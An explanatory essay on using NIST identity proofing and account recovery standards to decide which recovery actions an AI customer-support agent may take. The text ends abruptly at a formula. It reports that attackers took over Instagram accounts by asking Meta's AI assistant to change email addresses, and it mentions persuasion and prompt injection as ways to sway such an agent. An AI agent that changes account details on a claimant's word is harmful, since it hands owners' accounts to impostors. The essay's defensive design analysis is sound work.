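# Identity proofing standards as a blueprint for AI agents that handle account recovery

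## Account recovery and the AI agents that handle it

Account recovery is how people regain access to an online account when they can no longer log in, for example because they forgot a password, broke a phone, or lost the email address where the service sends codes. Companies have traditionally sent difficult cases to a help desk. Some now send them to an AI support agent, a language model that talks with customers and can use software tools to read or change accounts. The agent can reset a password or replace the email address on an account in seconds, at the request of someone nobody at the company has met.

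Deciding whether the person asking to recover an account owns it is an old problem, and detailed rules for it exist. One widely borrowed set is SP 800-63, the digital identity standard that the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in July 2025. It is less clear how well those rules fit a language model in a chat window.

### A second way into the account

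A recovery process has to admit people who lack the password or phone that normally guards the account, so it is a second way in. In *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for the digital identity association IDPro, Saxe (2021) argues that recovery must be at least as secure as the ordinary login. If it is weaker, users may stop bothering with their passwords, and attackers can use it to take control of other people's accounts, which is known as account takeover.

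Saxe needed tax forms once a year from the online portal that managed his family's shares. He could never remember the password, so each year he went to the recovery page, entered his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth, and collected the forms. The portal never made him set a new password and never notified the account holder.

An account is only as secure as its easiest way in. If it has n ways in, and the i-th takes an attacker c_i in money and effort, then breaking in takes min(c_1, …, c_n). Strengthening any other route doesn't change that minimum, and adding a new route can lower it but never raise it. A passkey (a cryptographic key that a fingerprint or PIN unlocks on the user's device) does little to protect an account that someone can also get into with a date of birth. The difficulty of each route also depends on the attacker. A stranger may have to buy a maiden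 name from a collection of breached data, while a former partner already knows it.

Recovery also gives a person more than a single login. Passwords, passkeys and code-generating apps are authenticators, and attaching one to an account so that it can open the account is called binding. NIST normally requires users to log in before binding a new authenticator, at the highest strength the account supports or the highest at which the new authenticator will be used, whichever is lower. People who complete recovery can bind new authenticators without that login, so an impostor who gets through once can return at will. If the impostor has also changed the contact address, the owner's recovery codes may go to the wrong person.

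Some requests that look like account recovery do not count as recovery. A user who has forgotten a password but still has a working passkey can log in with the passkey and bind a new password, which NIST treats as an ordinary binding.

### Authentication, identity proofing and authorisation

*Digital Identity Guidelines*, the main volume of SP 800-63 (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes in its glossary between three things that people commonly call "verifying" a customer. Authentication means proving possession and control of an authenticator already bound to the account. Identity proofing means collecting, validating and verifying information about a person to establish that a claimed identity is theirs. Authorisation is the decision to grant access.

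Suppose Ana opens a bank account online. She photographs her passport and her face, and the bank checks that the passport is genuine and that the faces match, which is identity proofing. The next day she logs in with a passkey. This is authentication, which confirms that the holder of the passkey has come back but adds no new evidence about her name. When she asks to raise her transfer limit, the bank's software decides whether she may, which is authorisation.

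Then Ana drops her phone in a lake and can no longer authenticate in the usual way. She is now a claimant, a person asking for access whose identity the bank has yet to establish. The bank still has to decide whether to authorise her to bind a new passkey, and it needs other evidence to do so. It might repeat the proofing and compare the result with its records, or accept a recovery code that she saved earlier. Her date of birth would be poor evidence, since Temoshok and colleagues do not accept answers to personal questions as secrets for authentication.

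Unlike many services, the bank established who Ana was at the start. A photo-sharing service may have let her sign up under a pseudonym. If she later presents a passport, it supports her claim to be Ana, but nothing in the service's records connects Ana to the account. NIST therefore rules out repeat proofing as a recovery method for accounts whose holders were never proofed.

### Security, privacy and ease of recovery

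Saxe describes the design problem as a triangle with security, privacy and access continuity at its corners. Access continuity is the ease with which owners keep or regain access, and a service that moves toward one corner moves away from another. The share portal was at the access corner. Saxe's bank combines access with security: its login is strong, and a customer who loses it can visit a branch with government identification. This arrangement gives up privacy, because the bank must know who its customers are. Reddit, the discussion site, is nearer the middle. It confirms an email address and lets users register several second factors and backup codes, but a user who loses all of them permanently loses the account. Saxe thinks any of the three could be right, depending on the threats a service faces.

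The idea of a trade-off among competing goods is useful but can be taken too far. By Saxe's own account, the share portal did badly on both privacy and security, so it looks more like a poor design than a trade-off. Several of his recommendations also improve account recovery with little harm to any of these goods. Services can prompt users to register a second authenticator while they can still log in, periodically check that a phone number still works, and notify the old address when someone changes it.

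A service faces this trade-off when it has taken all these steps and an owner still has none of the expected proof. The service can then ask for identity documents, accept weaker evidence, or refuse. Asking for documents can provoke a backlash, as Saxe recalls happened in 2022 when the US tax authority used the company ID.me for identity proofing. Refusing turns away some real owners, permanently in Reddit's case.

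### Why companies give the work to AI

Companies mostly promote AI support agents as a way to make support easier to access. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest example. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (December 2025), the company conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced tests of an AI support assistant on Facebook.

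Meta launched the assistant widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised round-the-clock help, replies typically in under five seconds, and support in every language Facebook and Instagram already supported. The assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", and its actions included resetting passwords, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. By 1 June, Tangermann (2026) was reporting in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* that attackers had gained access to Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to change the email address.

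Meta had some evidence that automation helped owners. In December, it announced that the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada, after changes that included better recognition of familiar devices and an optional selfie video. That figure predates the March launch and is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Approving more claimants of every kind would also raise it, and Meta gave no figure for impostors who got through.

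Saxe lists customer service last among the account recovery mechanisms and treats it as a channel through which the others operate. Staff may ask for a code or a document, or rely on a trusted colleague to vouch for someone. An AI agent makes that channel faster and cheaper, but like a human agent, it still needs proof of identity from another source.

### One request, from message to database

Meta's *Customer support* page describes the process from the customer's side. The customer opens the assistant and describes the problem in ordinary words. The assistant then provides information, guides the customer through some steps, or acts directly.

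Suppose a man writes that he has lost his phone and no longer uses the email address on his account. The chat software sends the model his message, the company's instructions and a list of available tools. The model then generates text, which is either a reply or a tool call, a structured request to other software such as "send a reset link for this account to this address". The model has no direct access to the database, so ordinary program code receives the call, finds the account, makes the change and returns a result, which the model uses to write its answer.

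An identity check could sit at any of these points:

1. Before the conversation. The service can examine the device and location from which the request comes. Meta already uses familiar devices and locations as signals in recovery.
2. In the conversation. The model asks for evidence and assesses the answer. The outcome then depends partly on what the claimant writes, so persuasion, or text crafted to override the model's instructions (prompt injection), may change it.
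3. At the tool call. Code between the model and the database refuses the request unless a separate record shows that the claimant has, for instance, entered a code sent to the address on file. This is a deterministic check: it gives the same answer whatever the claimant has written in the chat.
4. Inside the tool. A reset tool can lack any field for an address and send links only to the address already on the account. The model then has no way to send a link elsewhere.
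5. After the change. The service can notify the owner, as NIST requires after every recovery, or delay the change for a few days. A notification alone cannot prevent a takeover, and it helps only if the owner reads it in time.

A service can use several of these at once, but the man in the example shows why it might still rely on the conversation. He cannot read a code sent to his old email address, so a strict check at the tool call would stop him, and a tool that sends links only to that address would not help him. Blocking him is the right result if he is an impostor but a failure of service if he is the owner, and the two cases may look identical in the chat.

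NIST gives some discretion over account recovery to the credential service provider (CSP), the organisation that enrols users and manages their authenticators. Meta in effect plays this role for its own accounts. A CSP must support at least one of NIST's standard recovery methods. It may also add a method specific to its application, for which NIST's example is "interaction with a CSP agent", but it must base any such method on a documented risk analysis. A CSP that let an AI support agent approve recoveries on its own judgement would presumably have to do so under this provision.

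### The customer's identity and the agent's identity

The AI agent needs an identity too, because a company's systems must be able to identify which software is making a tool call. US federal policy already covers this. In *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*, Vought (2019) told federal agencies to manage digital identities for automated technologies, including AI, so that each is distinguishable and auditable, and to have ways of revoking their credentials.

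Managing a support agent's credentials and permissions and logging its actions is sensible, but it doesn't establish who the customer is. An agent with valid credentials and permission to change email addresses will present the same credentials whether it is acting for the real owner or an impostor. An audit log can show afterwards that the agent made the change. Determining whether the right person asked for it requires establishing the customer's identity, which is the subject of the proofing and recovery rules.

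NIST SP 800-63 deals with human users. Its scope statement uses "person" only for natural persons and does not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs on someone's behalf. It therefore largely leaves open the questions that would arise if a customer sent her own AI assistant to talk to support.

Temoshok and colleagues set some requirements for AI within identity systems. Organisations must document their uses of AI, disclose them to the services that rely on the results, and assess the privacy risks. They must also tell those who use their technology about its training methods, data and test results. These duties seem to cover an AI agent that takes part in recovery, but none of them specifies how much proof a claimant must give before the agent acts.

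### What SP 800-63 is and whom it binds

The standard has four volumes. The main one defines terms and describes a process for assessing risk. The others cover identity proofing (SP 800-63A), authentication (SP 800-63B) and federation (SP 800-63C), which is the passing of identity and login information from one system to another. Revision 4 took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. According to NIST, the changes include controls against forged media such as deepfakes and support for passkeys that sync between devices. In the text, a capitalized SHALL marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a permission. A service that does not meet a requirement does not conform to the standard, though law or contract determines whether it has to conform.

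US federal agencies have to follow NIST's guidelines. NIST develops them under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes it responsible for minimum requirements for federal information systems, apart from national security systems. In 2019, Vought, then acting director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, ordered agencies to implement Revision 3 "and any successive versions", so the order also covers Revision 4. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum dated 31 August 2026, gave agencies 240 days, until late April 2027, to run the standard's risk process on their public digital services that involve logins or identity checks.

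The standard is voluntary for everyone else. NIST says that private companies and state, local and tribal governments may consider using it where appropriate. The standard does not legally require Meta to run Instagram's recovery process in any particular way.

Some other bodies nonetheless write the standard into their own rules. The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation SOP* (2026) governs apps through which Americans get their own health records over a national exchange network. Under the version in force since 3 August 2026, an app's provider must use an approved CSP that proofs each user to at least the middle of NIST's three levels of identity assurance. Logins must reach at least the middle level of authentication assurance. The CSP issues a digitally signed token listing the details it has verified, and the provider must attach that token to its requests for records.

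A hospital that receives a request from an unfamiliar app needs to know what "verified" means. Borrowing a common scale saves the two sides from negotiating a definition each time. NIST gives interoperability between organisations as one purpose of its levels. The Sequoia Project also ties its proofing rule to the latest version of SP 800-63A, so the borrowed requirement changes when NIST updates the original.

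A social network recovering its own accounts has less need for a common scale, because it both performs the check and relies on the result, but it can still borrow the method. NIST describes its approach as risk-based rather than compliance-oriented, and expects organisations to adjust the controls to their services and users. A company that adopts the standard for an AI support agent would therefore begin by working out who a wrongful recovery could harm, and how.

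## Assurance levels and how a service chooses one

NIST uses levels to turn an estimate of harm into requirements. The identity assurance level (IAL) grades how firmly an organisation has established who a person is, and the authentication assurance level (AAL) grades how strong a login is. Both run from 1 to 3. A separate scale for federation matters only when one organisation accepts another's logins. An account's IAL and AAL determine what a claimant must produce to recover it, so a company has to set both before it can sensibly decide what an AI support agent may do.

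### What each identity level demands

Some accounts have no IAL, a case NIST calls "no identity proofing." The service doesn't have to link the account to a real person, although it may check a detail or two for other reasons.

IAL1 requires evidence, such as a document or its digital equivalent. SP 800-63A, the proofing volume by Temoshok and colleagues, grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to confirm the holder's identity, as banks and mobile phone operators do when they open accounts. Strong evidence also carries a photograph or other biometric, and a regulator or public body oversees its issuer. Superior evidence, such as an electronic passport, adds digital signatures that software can check, and its issuer must have enrolled the holder in an attended session.

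IAL1 requires only one piece of evidence, though fair evidence must either carry a biometric or allow a digital check. The CSP also collects core details such as name and date of birth and checks them against a reliable source. These details must include at least one government identifier, such as a passport number. The CSP then confirms that the applicant owns the evidence, for instance by sending a code to an address associated with it. NIST designed this level to limit attacks that scale easily, such as automated sign-ups and invented identities.

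IAL2 requires one piece of superior evidence, two pieces of strong evidence, or one strong piece and one fair piece. Remote applicants must show that they own every piece. For example, they might have their face compared with the photograph or log in to an account connected with the evidence. The level addresses attackers who target a particular victim, use stolen or crudely forged documents, or try simple social engineering to talk people into helping them.

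IAL3 accepts the same combinations of evidence, but a trained proofing agent must deal with the applicant at a site the CSP controls, in person or through a kiosk. The CSP must also collect and keep a biometric sample, partly to recognise the person in a later account recovery.

The 2017 revision used IAL1 for accounts whose holders had proved nothing about themselves, and many guides and vendor pages still give that outdated definition. A company relying on one of them could label its unproofed accounts IAL1 and wrongly conclude that it is allowed to recover them by repeating identity proofing.

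### What each login level demands

The authentication volume, SP 800-63B, defines the other scale. AAL1 gives what Temoshok and colleagues call basic confidence that the right person is logging in, and a password alone is enough. AAL2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from an app, or a passkey that the user unlocks with a fingerprint. A service at AAL2 must also offer at least one phishing-resistant login option, which a fake website cannot capture and reuse.

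AAL3 requires phishing-resistant login with a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware, which rules out passkeys that sync between devices. NIST recommends a fresh login at least every 30 days at AAL1 and every 24 hours at AAL2, and requires one at least every 12 hours at AAL3. A face or fingerprint never counts as an authenticator by itself and must be used with a physical device.

### Why there are two scales

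Suppose a nurse writes about her hospital under an invented name and logs in with a hardware security key. The key gives the website strong evidence that today's visitor is the person who registered it, but doesn't reveal who she is. Her account has no IAL, but her login is at AAL3. NIST expressly permits pseudonymous identifiers at every AAL.

A single scale could not describe her account. Rating it strong might make a reader think the site knew her name, while rating it weak might lead the site to let someone in on too little evidence. If she loses the key, a passport would not show that the account is hers, as with any unproofed account, so an AI agent that asked for one would put her anonymity at risk for no benefit.

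The scales are not fully independent, however. People who have been through proofing can usually see personal information about themselves in the account, so NIST requires the CSP to give them authenticators that support multi-factor login. An account whose strongest login is AAL1 therefore has no identity proofing under NIST's scheme, though an account without proofing can still have a stronger login.

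### From possible harm to a level

The main volume sets out a five-step procedure that federal agencies must use to choose assurance levels for all their online services. They assess the harm an impostor could do, and then the harm the identity checks themselves could do.

The organisation first describes what the service does, what data it handles, which groups use it and what each group can do there. It must also list everyone a failure could hurt, including people who don't use the service. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of an intruder in a power plant's control system, who could harm nearby towns. For a photo-sharing site, the list would include followers whom an impostor could defraud by posing as the account owner.

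The organisation then carries out an impact assessment for each user group. It assumes that an intruder has got in and rates the harm as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic) in at least five categories: disruption of the organisation's work, damage to reputation, exposure of information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment.

The organisation then combines the ratings into one. NIST doesn't prescribe a method, and the choice can change the result. Suppose low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, and the five ratings are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 1. Taking the highest, which NIST calls the high-water mark, gives 3, or high. An equally weighted average gives 7/5 = 1.4, which rounds to low. The organisation must document its method and apply it consistently across its services, so it should not switch methods to get a preferred result.

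In the third step, the organisation maps low, moderate and high impact to levels 1, 2 and 3. Before choosing an IAL, it asks whether it needs proofing at all. Proofing is unnecessary if the service needs no personal information for its transactions, and may be unnecessary if accepting unchecked details from users would do no significant harm. A service's IAL and AAL can differ. For example, a low-impact service that shows users their personal information might start at IAL1 and AAL2.

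In the fourth step, tailoring, the organisation must consider how the checks could harm privacy and exclude or exhaust users. It must also consider the particular attackers it faces, who may include users' relatives. It can then raise or lower a level, replace a required control with a comparable one, or add further controls. It records the original and final levels, the reasons for any difference and the remaining risks in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement. An organisation can therefore depart from much of the standard if it explains why in writing, and the value of the exercise depends heavily on how honest the explanation is.

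The last step is to keep measuring. The figures NIST recommends include recovery attempts, help desk resolution times, and confirmed and suspected fraud. They are most useful together, since an AI agent that approved every request would have short resolution times but let fraud through. An organisation may also have to return to earlier steps when it adds new functions, and giving an AI agent a tool that changes email addresses seems a clear case.

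### The European and British scales

The European Union grades electronic IDs as low, substantial or high under eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets each level's requirements for enrolment, issuing and replacing the ID, login, and the provider's management. An ID normally has to meet every requirement of a level to qualify for it, so its weakest part determines its single overall level. NIST grades identity proofing and login separately. No eIDAS level fits the nurse's account.

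The levels also differ in what they require. An eIDAS "low" ID can have a single login factor even though its holder has gone through an identity check, which NIST would not allow. IAL3, the top NIST level, requires an attended on-site session and a stored biometric. The proofing requirements for "high", the top eIDAS level, mention neither, so a company should not treat the two as equivalent.

At all three levels, the European Commission requires people replacing a lost ID either to meet the original proofing requirements again or to use another valid ID of the same or a higher level. An AI agent that issued a replacement because the claimant seemed genuine in the chat would break this rule even at the "low" level.

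Britain's Good Practice Guide 45 (GPG 45) covers identity checks, and a companion guide covers authenticators, so the British separate the two questions as NIST does. The 2024 text of GPG 45, *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, has four levels of confidence: low, medium, high and very high. A checker scores five things separately:

- the strength of the evidence
- whether it is genuine or valid
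- whether the identity has existed over time
- whether the identity is at high risk of fraud
- whether it belongs to the person claiming it

Each level has permitted combinations of scores, called identity profiles, and the scores are not added up. NIST's levels have no equivalent to these profiles. An eIDAS "substantial" ID counts as evidence with a score of 2 and a "high" ID as evidence with a score of 3, but the other checks still apply, so an eIDAS level does not convert directly into a British one.

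GPG 45 is especially helpful for account recovery because it describes its levels by the impostors they protect against. Low confidence reduces the risk from strangers. Medium also covers people with private information, such as someone in the victim's HR department, and high adds close friends and family. Very high adds people who disguise themselves as the victim. NIST describes its levels more by the sophistication of the attack, and the two orderings can differ. For example, NIST accepts a code posted to a validated home address as verification at IAL2, but warns that family members could intercept it. An IAL2 check done this way might therefore stop a distant criminal but not the victim's husband.

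The British scheme is also between versions. In June, the government published the final release of *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), the new GPG 45, which applies to new certifications from 2 September 2026. Services certified under the older rules have at least 15 months to move, according to *Commencing transition from 0.4 to 1.0* (2026), a notice from OfDIA, the UK's digital identity office. A British company's certificate may therefore refer to either version for some time.

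### Three accounts

NIST does not say which recovery actions an AI agent may take, but the assurance levels imply some limits. The authentication volume implies others, since it lets a CSP suspend a lost authenticator on weaker evidence than it needs to bind a new one. A wrongful lockout is usually easier to fix than an account takeover.

Ben posts photographs under a nickname to 300 followers. Someone who wrongly obtained a reset could read his private messages, delete his pictures and ask his friends for money. The damage to his reputation and the exposure of his messages could both be serious, so a moderate rating is reasonable. Ben still does not need proofing, because accepting a false name when he signed up did little harm. His account therefore has no IAL, but its login belongs at AAL2 because the account contains personal information.

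Ana's bank account is linked to a proofed identity. An impostor could empty it, and NIST's profile for IAL2 describes services where users can change financial details or commit fraud directly. That suggests a moderate rating, IAL2 and AAL2. But the financial category includes losses to any party, and losing her life savings would be catastrophic for Ana. A bank that took this literally and used the high-water mark would choose IAL3 and have to proof every customer on site. It could more plausibly stay at IAL2 and use tailoring to limit transfers for some days after a recovery.

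Tom administers a company's servers and can reset his colleagues' logins. An impostor with his access could steal the company's data, shut down its systems and create more accounts to get back in later. The victims would include the company's customers. NIST's profile for IAL3 includes administrator access to servers, and its profile for AAL3 includes privileged access that could lead to a major breach, so the rating is high and both levels are 3.

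| Account | Levels | The agent could start | The agent could complete | The agent should never touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's social media profile | No IAL, AAL2 | Sending recovery codes to addresses already on the account | A reset, after separate software has confirmed the required codes | Adding or replacing a recovery address for a claimant; accepting a passport as proof of ownership |
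| Ana's bank account | IAL2, AAL2 | A new proofing session in the bank's own system | Suspending a lost phone's passkey; binding a new one after that system has recorded a match | The recorded result of the proofing; transfer limits during recovery |
| Tom's administrator login | IAL3, AAL3 | An alert to security staff; an appointment for an on-site check | Nothing that restores access | Resets, new authenticators, changes to his contact details |

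In Tom's case, even the decision to suspend his account should probably go to a person. An attacker who could persuade the agent to suspend administrators could lock out the people trying to stop the attack. The agent should also have no tool for resetting Tom's login, because with one it could in effect access whatever Tom can.

A company might serve Tom and a trainee through the same chat window. NIST sets levels for each user group, so the permitted actions have to depend on the account. The software around the model can look up the account's group and provide only the tools allowed for that group. An impostor then gains nothing by describing an administrator's login as an ordinary one.

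### Valuable accounts without a proofed identity

NIST's guidelines focus mainly on a different kind of service, such as public benefits, where the person's legal identity usually matters. Ben's account might be worth little, but an artist with the same kind of pseudonymous profile could have a million followers and earn her living through it. The IAL scale doesn't help either of them, because an account's value has no effect on whether its owner's identity has been proofed.

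The IAL measures an account's link to a real person, but part of the objection treats it as a measure of the account's importance. The impact assessment counts lost income and reputation whether or not the service knows the victim's name, and a high rating leads to AAL3 with or without an IAL. The artist's account can therefore have a login as strong as Tom's, along with demanding recovery rules.

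A harder problem is that NIST groups users by what they can do in the service. This works for a tax website, where a tax adviser can see clients' returns and an ordinary taxpayer cannot, but on a social network the artist and Ben can do the same things. *Checking users' identities*, a page of UK government guidance, advises services to accept less risk when they offer something of high value, such as money or a licence. A government department has a fair idea of the value of what it provides, but a social network gives everyone the same empty profile, and most of its value comes from what the owner later does with it.

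An average loss can be badly misleading. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and a takeover would cost the owner $50 for 999,000 of them and $100,000 for the other thousand. The average loss is (999,000 × 50 + 1,000 × 100,000) / 1,000,000, or about $150. Yet the thousand valuable accounts make up two thirds of the possible loss, and attackers can see which ones they are. If the platform used the highest loss for everyone, it would have to require hardware-bound keys even from owners who would lose only $50.

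NIST's procedure does allow a better answer, because organisations can define finer impact levels and their own assessment methods, and add controls for specific threats. A platform could require phishing-resistant logins for accounts above a certain audience size or income, and have trained staff handle their recoveries. It would have to reassess accounts as they grew, since one with 300 followers may have 300,000 within six months.

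Owners could also link a real identity to a pseudonymous account in advance. NIST recommends that CSPs let users move to a higher IAL, and requires users to log in at the strongest level available on the account before they start. A platform could adopt the same rule for unproofed accounts. The artist would show her passport while she still had access, the public would continue to see only her pseudonym, and she could use repeat proofing if she lost her phone. An impostor could not attach his own passport through the support chat, because he could not log in. However, the platform would then know who the artist is, which the nurse in the earlier example might reasonably refuse.

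The standard cannot ensure that anyone checks a private platform's assessment. A federal agency's authorising officials should ask for evidence that it followed the procedure. A CSP that serves other organisations must tell them where it departs from the rules, and they can switch to another provider. A social network that recovers only its own accounts has neither authorising officials nor client organisations to check its assessment, and its users bear much of the loss if that assessment is too optimistic.

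Government agencies are a partial exception because they must also prepare an acceptance statement for outside services that support their work. Temoshok and colleagues include social media platforms among these services. An agency with an official profile therefore has to consider what an impostor could do with it. If the platform's recovery process is too weak, the agency can add its own protections or stop using the platform, but it cannot change the rules the platform's support agent follows.

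## Recovery methods in the NIST standard

Once a service has chosen levels for an account, section 4.2 of SP 800-63B (Temoshok et al.) allows four ways for a locked-out user to get back in: codes the user saved in advance, codes the service issues on request, codes sent through a trusted friend, and repeated identity proofing. The previous revision, preserved in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, relied more heavily on repeated proofing and on whichever login factor the user still had. It only recommended notifying the owner afterwards, which is now required.

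### Saved recovery codes

A saved recovery code is a long random string that the service gives the user, preferably at enrolment, to print or write down and keep offline. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, which means at least 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) equally likely values. The service must store only a hash of the code, the output of a one-way function. The service can check a submitted code against the hash, but the code cannot practically be worked out from the hash. Each code works once, and the service must then issue a new one.

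A code's length matters most if someone steals the database. A thief could hash every six-digit code in a moment and find the match, but trying all 2^64 values of a 64-bit code would take about 585 years at a billion guesses a second.

Hashing also prevents an AI support agent from revealing the saved code, even if the agent can read the whole account record and the claimant is persuasive. The agent could still do harm by issuing a replacement code, which NIST lets users request at any time after enrolment. A replacement opens the account just as the original did, so the agent should not be able to issue one to somebody who has neither logged in nor completed recovery. Issuing a replacement must also trigger a notification to the owner.

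Apple offers an optional 28-character recovery key. Even if the key consisted only of random digits, it would have about 93 bits of entropy (28 × log₂10). It works together with a trusted phone number and an Apple device, so someone who stole only the key could not use it. Setting up a key turns off Apple's standard recovery process, and a user who later needs the key but cannot provide it loses the account permanently.

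### Issued recovery codes

An issued code can be much shorter because it expires. Temoshok and colleagues require at least six random decimal digits or the equivalent, and the service may send the code as a number, a secure link or a QR code. A code sent by text message or voice call is valid for at most 10 minutes, and one sent by email for at most 24 hours. A code sent by post is valid for at most 21 days within the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere. Services that offer this method must let users register at least two recovery addresses.

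NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prohibits email for out-of-band authentication, in which a service sends a login secret over a separate channel, but allows it for recovery codes. An emailed code therefore cannot be a login factor at AAL2, but it can supply half of what a claimant needs to recover an AAL2 account. For an AAL1 account, it can be enough alone. The exemption is understandable because email may be a service's only way to reach a customer, but it makes the account depend heavily on the security of the mailbox.

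An AI agent can request that a code be sent without seeing it. Other software can generate the code, send it and compare it with what the claimant enters, then give the agent a yes or no. If the agent could read the code, an impostor could try to talk the agent into revealing it.

### The chance of guessing a code

NIST caps consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator on one account at 100, after which the service must disable that authenticator. The same limit applies to both saved and issued recovery codes. A six-digit code has 10^6 possible values, so an attacker who tries 100 different ones succeeds with probability

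100 / 10^6 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the code changes after every guess, the probability is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^100, which is almost the same. The same 100 guesses succeed against a 64-bit saved code with a probability of about 5 × 10^−18.

This calculation assumes that requesting a new code does not reset the count. NIST forbids such a reset for out-of-band login secrets. It does not repeat this rule for recovery codes, although the cap would offer little protection without it. If a service reset the count with each new code and let an attacker request one every 10 minutes, the attacker would get 144 batches of 100 guesses a day. The chance of success after d days would be 1 − (1 − 10^−4)^(144d), which reaches about one half after 48 days.

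The cap also applies per account rather than per attacker, so somebody who makes 100 guesses on each of 10,000 accounts will succeed once on average. A large platform therefore has good reason to use the lower limits that NIST permits. A limit of five attempts, for example, would reduce the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 200,000 per account.

A low cap makes it easier for an attacker to lock the owner out by deliberately using up the attempts. Temoshok and colleagues suggest tests for bots and waits that lengthen from 30 seconds to an hour as failures accumulate. They chose a cap of 100 partly to limit how many people would exceed it and need account recovery. That reasoning is less reassuring when the code is itself the means of recovery.

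### Recovery contacts

A recovery contact is a trusted person who receives a code and passes it on to the user. Temoshok and colleagues allow an extra 24 hours for this, so a texted code can remain valid for 24 hours and 10 minutes. Services must let users view and manage their contacts, and should remind them every year to review the list. These reviews matter because a contact chosen at enrolment, such as a husband, may be estranged from the user by the time she needs his help.

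Apple lets users choose up to five contacts. A locked-out user first verifies some account information, then speaks to a contact in person or by phone. The contact can generate a six-digit code on their own device, and Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* tells the contact to give the code only to the friend or relative directly. Apple does not know who a user's contacts are, so its support staff could not reveal them to an impostor.

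Google sends the information in the opposite direction. According to Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, the locked-out user gets a number that expires in 15 minutes and tells it to the contact, who has to pick it from three on their own device. A contact who tapped at random would be right a third of the time. NIST rejects such short lists for out-of-band login because the claimant might guess, but in Google's design the contact chooses rather than the claimant. Google may also ask for further verification afterwards.

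Google also makes it hard for an attacker to add a recovery contact to take over an account. An invited contact has up to seven days to accept and cannot help with recovery until another seven days have passed. Users cannot add a contact while locked out. An AI agent that could add contacts during a recovery chat would undo this protection.

A recovery contact may recognise the account owner's voice or ask about something they did together, which a company cannot easily do. But contacts have no training in spotting impostors, and a contact may be the one trying to get into the account. Requiring a second, different kind of proof helps with both problems.

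### Repeated identity proofing

NIST recommends that services offer repeated proofing for any account with an IAL. The service repeats the necessary steps at the original level and confirms that the claimant's identity is consistent with the account. If it kept a biometric sample or a good copy of the original evidence, it may repeat only the verification step. Ana's bank, for example, might compare a new picture of her face with the passport photograph on file.

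A thief can pass identity proofing with a genuine passport in his own name, so it is essential to match the result to the account. If the proofing system reports only that he passed, an AI agent might give him access to someone else's account. The system should instead report whether the claimant matches the person enrolled in that account.

### Which combination an account needs

The required proof depends on the strongest login the account supports and on whether the service ever proofed its holder.

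| Account | What the claimant must produce |
|---|---|
| AAL1, which is always unproofed | One saved code, issued code or code from a recovery contact |
| AAL2, unproofed | Two codes from different methods, or one code plus a login with a single-factor authenticator |
| AAL2, proofed | Either of the combinations above, or repeated proofing |
| AAL3, proofed at IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as for a proofed AAL2 account |
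| AAL3, proofed at IAL3 | A match with the biometric from the original on-site session; the CSP may also ask for the original evidence |
| AAL3, unproofed | One code, if the text is taken literally |

Temoshok and colleagues count saved codes, issued codes and recovery contacts as the "different methods". A code sent to Ben's recovery email and another sent to his recovery phone do not satisfy the rule together, because both are issued codes. But if Ben normally logs in with texted codes, his phone is also an authenticator. The text then counts as a login with a single-factor authenticator, and the emailed code completes the combination. Whether the two codes are enough therefore depends on how the service registered his phone number.

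If Ben loses his phone but remembers his password, he can use the password and an emailed code. If he has forgotten the password too, he needs the emailed code and either a saved code or a recovery contact. An AI agent cannot make up for a missing item by asking more questions.

Recovery requirements at AAL3 depend on whether the account holder was proofed at IAL3. If not, recovering a hardware-bound login requires nothing stronger than recovering an ordinary passkey. Tom, who was proofed at IAL3, has to match the biometric that his employer's CSP collected on site.

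Neither the AAL2 rule nor the AAL3 rule covers the nurse with a hardware key and an invented name. The AAL2 rule applies to accounts that reach AAL2 at most, and the AAL3 rule mentions only proofed accounts. Her account falls only under the general rule for unproofed accounts, which a single code satisfies. This is probably an oversight, since it would be strange to require two items from Ben and one from her. A careful service would apply at least the AAL2 combinations to her account.

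### Recovery, binding and new addresses

Whether a user must go through recovery before binding a new authenticator depends on how strongly they can still log in. Suppose Ben wants to add a passkey for use at AAL2. If he can log in with his password and a code-generating app, he can bind the passkey in the ordinary way. If he has only the password, he can reach only AAL1, so he has to go through recovery first. The software can determine which case applies from the login he has completed, without relying on his explanation in the chat.

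Some requests that sound like routine updates count as binding a new authenticator. NIST treats changing the phone number that receives login codes this way, so a user who says "I have a new number, please update it" must log in at the appropriate level. Even a logged-in user adding an authenticator on another device has to transfer a binding code from one device to the other. NIST requires the code to have at least 40 bits if the user also enters an account identifier and 112 bits otherwise. The code works once, expires within 10 minutes and must not be sent by email.

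When a user adds a recovery address that identity proofing has not already checked, the service must send a confirmation code to it and require the user to enter the code. This catches typing errors and prevents someone from registering an address whose messages they cannot read, but it does not show that the user owns the account.

A stranger could tell an AI agent that Ben's email has changed and give an address the stranger created that morning. If the agent sends a code there, the stranger can read it back correctly, but this shows only that he can read his own email. Attackers requested this kind of email change from Instagram's assistant in 2026.

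Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. Evidence multiplies the odds that a claimant is the owner by

P(correct code | owner) / P(correct code | impostor).

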